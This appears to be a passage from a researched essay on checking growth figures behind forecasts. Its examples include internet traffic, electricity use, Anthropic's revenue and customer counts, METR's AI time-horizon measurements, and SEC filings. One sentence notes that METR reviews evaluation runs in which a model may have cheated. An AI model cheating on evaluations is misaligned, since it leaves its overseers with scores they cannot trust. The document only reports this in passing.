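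The agreement is still worth something. A survey of programmers and a company's sales could easily have implied very different thresholds, and they didn't. How much it is worth depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. If n forecasts each have a typical error of σ, and ρ is the correlation between any two of those errors, the typical error of their average is

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

If three forecasts are each typically off by two years and their errors are independent, their average is typically off by 1.2 years. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically off by 1.9 years, hardly better than a single forecast. Adding more forecasts with the same correlation can never bring the typical error below 1.8 years.

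Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that the evidence is stronger because independent methods agree: expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates. They add that all these methods have serious limitations. But experts and traders read the compute-based forecasts, and all of them saw the same new AI models come out, so part of the shift is a shared response to the same events.

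Alexander observes that the recalculated date of 2030 matches what people in the field now expect. Crox took the new growth rates from Epoch AI, whose data also inform many of those expectations, so some of the match comes from using the same source.

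## Which checks catch a wrong growth figure early

Before using a growth figure in a forecast, a reader can trace it to the measurement behind it, compare what was measured with what is claimed, check which dates it covers, redo the arithmetic, and work out whether the rate would exceed a physical or human limit. These checks rarely need private data, and most of the wrong figures described so far would have failed at least one of them on the day they were published. Regulators, auditors and open data can catch some errors that a reader can't, though usually later.

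### Five checks a reader can run

To trace a figure, a reader follows its citations back to a description of the measurement. Often the citations end before reaching one. Fact-checkers at Full Fact could not verify a figure that the British minister Robert Jenrick quoted about Albanian men who claimed to be children, because the Home Office had published no data on the subject, according to Research Live's *Concerns raised over transparency of Home Office statistics*. A figure that can't be traced may still be right, but the reader lacks the definition and dates she needs for the other checks.

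Finding the source is often not enough. The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), which oversees official statistics in the UK, has noticed since 2021 that more of its cases involve publicly available figures that mislead because they lack context, rather than figures nobody can find. The reader therefore has to compare what the source measured with what the claim describes. For example, Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* that 11,900 "organisations and prosumers" (individuals who use a product professionally) each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the twelve months to September 2026, up from 950 a year earlier. The number of customers above that threshold grew 12.5-fold, not the total number of customers. A customer who spent $10,000 in the first year and $120,000 in the second joins the count without being new, so the count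 also rises when existing customers' spending passes $100,000.

Anthropic's revenue also shows why the dates matter. Its annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $30 billion by 6 April, according to company statements collected by Willison (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) gives revenue of $4.73 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and more than $11.5 billion for the second. Growth then slowed to 45 per cent in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

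| Window | Growth in the window | Annual growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 to 6 April 2026 (annualised revenue) | 3.3x | about 100x |
| First to second quarter of 2026 | 2.4x | about 35x |
| First half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | 14x | 14x |
| Second to third quarter of 2026 | 1.45x | 4.4x |

All four rates are accurate, and the highest is more than 20 times the lowest. If a writer quotes one without its dates, a forecaster can't tell which part of the year it covers.

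A reader can check the arithmetic by converting the rate to an annual growth factor, compounding it over the period and comparing the result with any total the writer gives. The 2022 review with the 100-day figure contradicts itself, because the million-fold rise it reports over five years requires a doubling time shorter than 100 days. Other figures only appear to conflict. Axios reported annualised revenue above $65 billion for Anthropic, although four times the second quarter's revenue is only $46 billion. Both figures can be right, because annualised revenue is typically calculated from the latest month, and a fast-growing company earns much more in that month than in an average month of the previous quarter. Third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or $67 billion a year, later supported the higher figure.

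The limit test asks what else would have to be true. Suppose the largest training run really had doubled every 100 days between AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 and April 2024, when the World Economic Forum published the claim. That is 23.7 doublings:

1.5 × 10^23 × 2^23.7 ≈ 2 × 10^30 operations

An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, and OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 of them at the end of 2023. In a year at full speed they could perform

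100,000 × 10^15 × 3.2 × 10^7 = 3.2 × 10^27 operations

The training run would have taken more than 600 years. Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips OpenAI had came out later, but a reader who overestimated the number tenfold would still have got 60 years. The test works only because the original data were about training runs. The Forum's vaguer wording, the computing power needed for "sustaining AI's growth", is harder to refute because it doesn't specify a quantity to compare with a limit.

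### The checks applied to known cases

The dates in the fourth column are when a reader with access to the cited sources could first have found the error.

| Claim | Error | Check that exposes it | Possible from | Correction published | Did the claim survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet traffic doubles every 100 days | Rate of 1995–96 applied to later years | Dates | April 1998 | October 1998 | Yes, until at least late 2000 |
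| Computing uses 13% of US electricity and will use half | Too many machines, too much power for each | Limits, for the forecast | May 1999 | December 1999 | Yes, until at least May 2002 |
| Facebook's average video viewing time | Divided by too few viewers | None from outside | Only with Facebook's data | September 2016 | No, Facebook admitted the error |
| Algorithms improve about 1.3x a year (too low) | Based on one image-recognition task, then lowered | Quantity | 2020 | By 2025 | No, later models use about 3x |
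| AI computing doubles every 100 days | Old rate for the largest training runs applied to all AI | Dates and quantity | 2022 | Slower rate published in February 2022 | Yes, still online in July 2026 |
| ChatGPT had 100 million users in two months | Outside estimate of visitors repeated as a count of users | Tracing and quantity | February 2023 | Lower figures reported at the time, never settled | Yes |
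| Task length levels off at three to four hours (too low) | Data stopped just before a longer result | Dates | February 2026 | Contrary result already public | No, later models passed it |
| AI becomes three times as capable each year | Growth in task length applied to capability | Quantity | 2026 | METR's general warnings, January 2026 | Too early to know |

For a claim about past growth, checking the dates of the underlying data usually catches an error earliest. The Commerce Department's report of April 1998 cited a paper whose data ended in 1996. A reader who obtained that paper would have found the problem six months before Coffman and Odlyzko's correction, and more than two years before Odlyzko's calculation about modem speeds became decisive. Limit tests like that calculation take longer to catch an error in past growth because the error must first compound.

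A limit test can catch a wrong forecast immediately, because the forecaster has already compounded the growth. Readers didn't have to wait until 2010 to see that if computers used half of the grid's electricity, too little would be left for everything else. They also didn't need to know how Huber and Mills had counted mainframes, which Koomey's group learned through a line-by-line examination.

The dates would have been just as useful for checking Ge and colleagues' simple S-curve of February 2026, which was too low. METR's online update list shows that it added Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, and that model's horizon was already above the curve's ceiling. Anyone who compared the end of the paper's data with the current chart could have rejected the curve on the day the paper appeared. The same comparison would not have ruled out the paper's more complicated model.

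The five checks can't settle every case. Only OpenAI's own records could show how many people used ChatGPT in January 2023. Facebook's advertisers could not recalculate an average without knowing how many people had started each video. SWE-bench Verified looked sound to most readers until at least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 difficult tasks. Checking a past growth rate also can't show how long it will last. OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents doubled about every month for a while in 2026, but a reader who confirmed this would still have had to guess whether it would continue in 2027.

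### Open data and correction logs

METR publishes its analysis code and raw data along with a dated list of changes. One entry records a fix on 3 March 2026, eleven days after the affected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the mistake had raised the time horizons of recent models more than those of older ones. It therefore slightly inflated the growth rate as well as the levels. Anyone who copied the chart in February can see from the log that their copy is out of date, whereas the World Economic Forum updated its article without noting the change.

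Outsiders have used METR's data to find weaknesses in its measurements. *How to game the METR plot* points out that most of the frontier's progress in 2025 was between horizons of one and four hours, where METR had only 14 tasks. If a model's true success rate on such tasks is 50 per cent, its score on 14 independent tasks will typically be off by 13 percentage points. METR has since added tasks. The criticism was possible only because METR had published the length of each task.

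Critics can still disagree when the data is open. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* calculates that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty and METR's method ignores this. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a different measure, the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than the people METR hired. That measure doubled every 1.9 months over a period in which METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months. The first analysis mostly changes the level of the horizons, and its author expects it to move forecast dates by no more than about a year. The second would make those dates much earlier, but it doesn't correct METR's growth rate because it measures something else.

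The first of these critics argues that because the topics of METR's tasks are public, a company could train its models on similar problems and raise their horizons, perhaps without meaning to. METR keeps most of the tasks themselves private for that reason, so outsiders can't fully repeat its work. The critic who found the 80% horizons too long lacked some of the raw data on human times and warned that the resulting uncertainty ranges were too narrow. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, partly because people have to review runs in which the model may have cheated. It also leaves out some prominent models.

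### A second measure from different data

A reanalysis of the same tasks can't show whether the tasks are unusual. In the discussion of *How to game the METR plot*, one commenter accepts that current measurements are noisy but argues that the preceding six years and similar trends in other datasets also support the exponential trend. That is the better defence, because a fault in METR's 14 tasks could not explain why horizons double at almost the same rate on WeirdML.

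A second measure, electricity sales, also helped to check Mills's electricity figures. The slowdown in sales was only a warning sign, but the sales records were available immediately, while the detailed recount took months.

The two measures need separate sources of error. Anthropic's quarterly revenue is a useful check on its annualised revenue, since a company can choose a good month more easily than a good quarter, but both figures come from the same accounts, so an accounting error could affect both. The two measures also need to describe the same quantity. Readers who compared X's old user claims with a new filing could have mistaken a change of source for a fall in users, as explained below.

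Building a second measure of growth costs money, and someone has to start building it before anyone knows whether the first is wrong. In the late 1990s, no carrier had a reason to pay for a second measure of internet traffic.

### Forecasts recorded in advance

A forecaster who writes down a prediction finds out sooner whether her growth rate is wrong. How soon depends on the gap between the competing rates and on how accurately people can measure the result. If two forecasters start from the same level and assume doubling times of d1 and d2 months, the ratio between their forecasts reaches R after

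log2(R) × d1·d2/(d2 − d1) months

If the measurement could be wrong by a factor of R, this is roughly the earliest time at which it could tell them apart.

| Doubling times to tell apart | Possible measurement error | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days or 12 months (internet traffic) | 3x | 7 months |
| 4 or 7 months (task length) | 2x | 9 months |
| 3.4 or 5.2 months (training compute) | 3x | 16 months |

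If someone had used the claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days to record a prediction in April 1998, even a rough estimate of traffic the following winter would have been enough to reject the claim.

METR's original trend failed this kind of test by underestimating growth. In March 2025, METR reported a doubling time of seven months, which implies 2.4-fold growth over nine months. One of the measure's main creators, writing for METR (2026), put the actual growth over the nine months after the paper at about sixfold. METR had not offered the trend as a firm prediction, but a forecaster who recorded it as one would have known by the end of the year that it was too slow.

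Some forecasters, including Cotra and the AI Futures Project, have also changed their minds because of forecasts they recorded. But these two graded their own forecasts and had to make some debatable decisions about what counted, and forecasters can overcorrect in response to a single score.

### Regulators of official statistics

The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) is a public body whose job includes criticising the misuse of statistics. It considered 167 such cases in the year to March 2026 and closed half of them within 22 days (OSR, *Annual Report 2025/26*, 2026). OSR judges a statement by how a reasonable person would interpret it, so a literally true statement can still fail (UK Statistics Authority, *Letter to leaders of political parties*, 2026). "Compute grows five-fold each year" would probably fail, because a reasonable reader could take it to describe all AI computing.

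In the summer of 2026 members of the public and journalists complained to OSR about NHS England, which runs the health service in England. NHS England had published estimates of the benefits of its Federated Data Platform, a system for using hospital data, based on comparisons of hospitals' performance before and after they adopted it. On 6 June it added a sentence to its description of methods saying that these comparisons could not show cause and effect because it had not controlled for other factors. NHS England told OSR that it had never claimed otherwise. OSR welcomed the new sentence but understood why many readers saw it as a significant change.

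The Office for Statistics Regulation's *NHS England Federated Data Platform (FDP)* (2026) reports that NHS England agreed to put the warning on the main page, announce changes in method when it made them, and set a schedule for publishing the figures for individual hospital trusts. NHS England had also commissioned an independent evaluation from Imperial College. It then promised quarterly updates highlighting any changes in the calculations, which amounts to a correction log. Although the case wasn't about a growth rate, people made a familiar mistake by treating the change after adoption as the effect of the system.

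This is good evidence that a regulator can change what a public body publishes, but there is less evidence that it can stop a misleading claim from coming back. During the campaigns for the 2026 Scottish and Welsh elections, the Office for Statistics Regulation issued a statement about misleading comparisons of NHS waiting times across the UK. It had already investigated similar claims in January and March, according to its *Public confidence and use of statistics*.

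OSR also covers only official statistics and public bodies' use of data. If a British ministry had published the 100-day figure for internet traffic, OSR could have asked where it came from, but it has no such role for a company's claims about its users or an AI developer's benchmark scores.

### Company filings and audits

American companies that sell shares to the public face stricter rules about their figures. In early 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published *Commission Guidance on Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition*, which covers the performance metrics, such as numbers of users, that companies include when they explain their results to investors. According to KPMG's *SEC issues MD&A guidance on KPIs and metrics* (2020), a company should generally define each metric and explain how it is calculated, why it is useful to investors and how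 managers use it.

EY (2020) notes that the guidance did not change the existing rules, which already required companies to include whatever information would keep a metric from misleading, but it gave the SEC's staff something specific to cite. In a letter quoted by JD Supra, the staff asked a company why it discussed its subscribers, unique users and cancellation rate on investor calls without analysing them in its filings. The company agreed to revise its future filings and include comparable figures for earlier periods, though one letter doesn't show how often this works.

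Two filings by AI companies in 2026 give a better idea of what the rules achieve. In May, SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI and the social network X, filed to sell shares. It reported that its AI platforms had more than 1.3 billion "supported accounts". According to Manuel (2026), in *SpaceX Files Its S-1*, the filing also shows that X and the chatbot Grok together had about 550 million monthly users, and that about 117 million people a month used Grok's AI features. A reader who took 1.3 billion as the number of people using SpaceX's AI would overstate it elevenfold, but the filing includes the figures and time periods needed to avoid that mistake.

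Social Media Today pointed out that X had repeatedly claimed 600 million monthly users for two years. X's SEC filing gives 550 million for March 2026, up from 520 million in December. A forecaster who compared the new figure with the old claims would see an 8 per cent fall, while the filing alone shows 6 per cent growth in three months. The earlier figure may have been too high, or X may have lost users and then regained some. Either way, X used a lower number when it had to file one with the SEC. The disclosure is still incomplete, because X once broke its daily posts down into originals, replies and reposts, and Social Media Today could not tell what the newer total of 350 million included.

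Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed publicly in October, carries the standard cover warning that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has vouched for the document's accuracy. Securities rules require a company to define its figures and expose it to lawsuits if they are misleading, but the SEC does not recount the company's customers.

The rules also cannot control how others restate a definition afterwards. The day after Anthropic's filing, Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, described the 11,900 organisations and prosumers as "enterprises", which could lead a reader to think that individual professionals were not in the count. Tully also wrote that Anthropic collected 67 cents in sales for every dollar it spent on computing infrastructure in late 2025, but gave the ratio as 0.69, a discrepancy that hardly matters.

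OpenAI may take longer to publish its definitions, because its listing is now expected in 2027, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Until it files publicly, readers have only its announcements of weekly users.

An independent audit goes further than disclosure because the auditor can see the underlying records. Newspapers have long paid for audits of their circulation so that advertisers will trust the figures. The auditor of a company's accounts doesn't normally vouch for its user counts, so a company would have to commission a separate check. The Facebook case suggests this could be worth the cost. An auditor who compared the company's stated definition with its calculation would have had a good chance of noticing the mistake, though no auditor was tested on it. An audit also checks only that a company followed its own definition, so an audited count of 1.3 billion accounts would still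 be a poor estimate of how many people use Grok.

### How far corrections travel

Even a clear correction may not reach the people who repeat a claim. The best measurement among the cases above comes from Letrud and Hernes's study of academic myths, in which articles that cited a correction affirmed the myth nearly twelve times as often as they rejected it. The count includes only writers who had come across the correction or copied a reference to it, so it leaves out those who repeated the myth without hearing of the correction.

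For growth figures we have only individual cases, but they suggest that errors keep being repeated for years after a correction. Coffman and Odlyzko published their correction in October 1998, yet Business Week was still writing on 9 October 2000 that internet traffic was "doubling every three months", according to Odlyzko's *Internet traffic growth*. Newsweek repeated an inflated figure for computers' electricity use 29 months after Koomey's group had corrected it. The claim that AI computing doubles every 100 days was still on the World Economic Forum's website more than four years after better estimates came out. These cases were found by looking for late repetitions, so they can't show how long the delay typically is.

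Specialists can miss the first correction too. Notes from the internet research centre CAIDA, *what happened instead of measurement*, credit Odlyzko's November 2000 essay and say that true traffic data took five years to appear. But Coffman and Odlyzko had published their first estimates two years before that essay. The essay had a memorable calculation about modems and was easier to pass on. Dave Farber sent its abstract to the Interesting People mailing list the month it came out.

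The correction did reach some people who needed it. J. P. Morgan and McKinsey based their own estimate of traffic growth partly on Coffman and Odlyzko's work, as Odlyzko acknowledged. A correction, like an error, can be counted several times as it spreads, so their agreement was weaker evidence for the slower rate than it seemed.

Corrections probably reach the most people when the publisher of the original figure changes it in place. Anyone who looks up Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's website finds the corrected horizon, even if they never heard about the mistake. The Commerce Department, however, left its report unchanged, and the people who quoted it had no reason to read the correction, which was in a paper by two researchers at AT&T.

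### The cost of rejecting true growth

Each of these checks can also lead a reader to dismiss a true figure. In 1996, internet traffic was doubling about every 100 days. A careful analyst who had seen traffic double annually for the previous four years would have asked for data over a longer period, and would have underestimated how much traffic networks had to carry that year.

Comparing a claim with earlier growth is riskier still. Odlyzko's figures show that traditional phone traffic was growing about 10 per cent a year and mobile services 30 to 40 per cent. Even private data networks had grown only 30 to 40 per cent a year in the 1990s. The internet's true rate, about 100 per cent a year, also looked implausible by comparison, so a reader who rejected every rate far above precedent would have rejected the correct figure as well as the inflated one.

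Tracing has a similar drawback, because some accurate figures have no public source at first. In August 2026 Axios reported Anthropic's second-quarter revenue as $11.5 billion, based on documents that Bloomberg had seen but readers had not. In its October filing, the company reported almost the same figure, $11.6 billion. Someone who ignored the August figure until she could trace it would have gone without it for two months while Anthropic's revenue was still growing quickly.

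The recent growth in time horizons may be the most important example for AI forecasts. *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing about 10x a year on METR's expanded set of tasks, compared with about 3x before 2024. A rate based on two years of data deserves suspicion, and the post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. But as of November 2026, METR still found exponential growth on some tasks that a program can check. A forecaster who kept using the long-run rate would have underestimated the best models by a larger factor each month.

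The table of cases can't be used to estimate how often each check raises a false alarm, because every figure in it turned out to be wrong or at least doubtful. A check that rejected every growth figure would have a perfect record on it. People noticed most of these figures because they were famous. The table also leaves out errors that nobody has found, which may be the ones these checks are worst at catching.

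False alarms matter because most growth figures are probably about right. Suppose one in ten is inflated, and a check catches 80 per cent of the inflated figures but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the sound ones. Out of 600 figures, it would flag 48 inflated ones and 54 sound ones. More than half of its warnings would be false, even though it performs well on known errors.

A failed check is usually a reason to widen a forecast rather than discard the figure. If a rate of 10x a year comes from only two years of data, a forecaster can calculate one date with that rate and another with the older rate of 3x, then look for evidence that favors one over the other. She should be stricter with a figure that involves an outright contradiction or breaks a physical limit, because more data can't fix those problems.

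To measure the checks' real error rates, researchers would have to sample growth figures at random as they are published, run the checks immediately and wait several years to see which figures were sound. If one in ten was inflated, they would need about 600 figures to estimate, to within ten percentage points, what share of the inflated ones a check catches.
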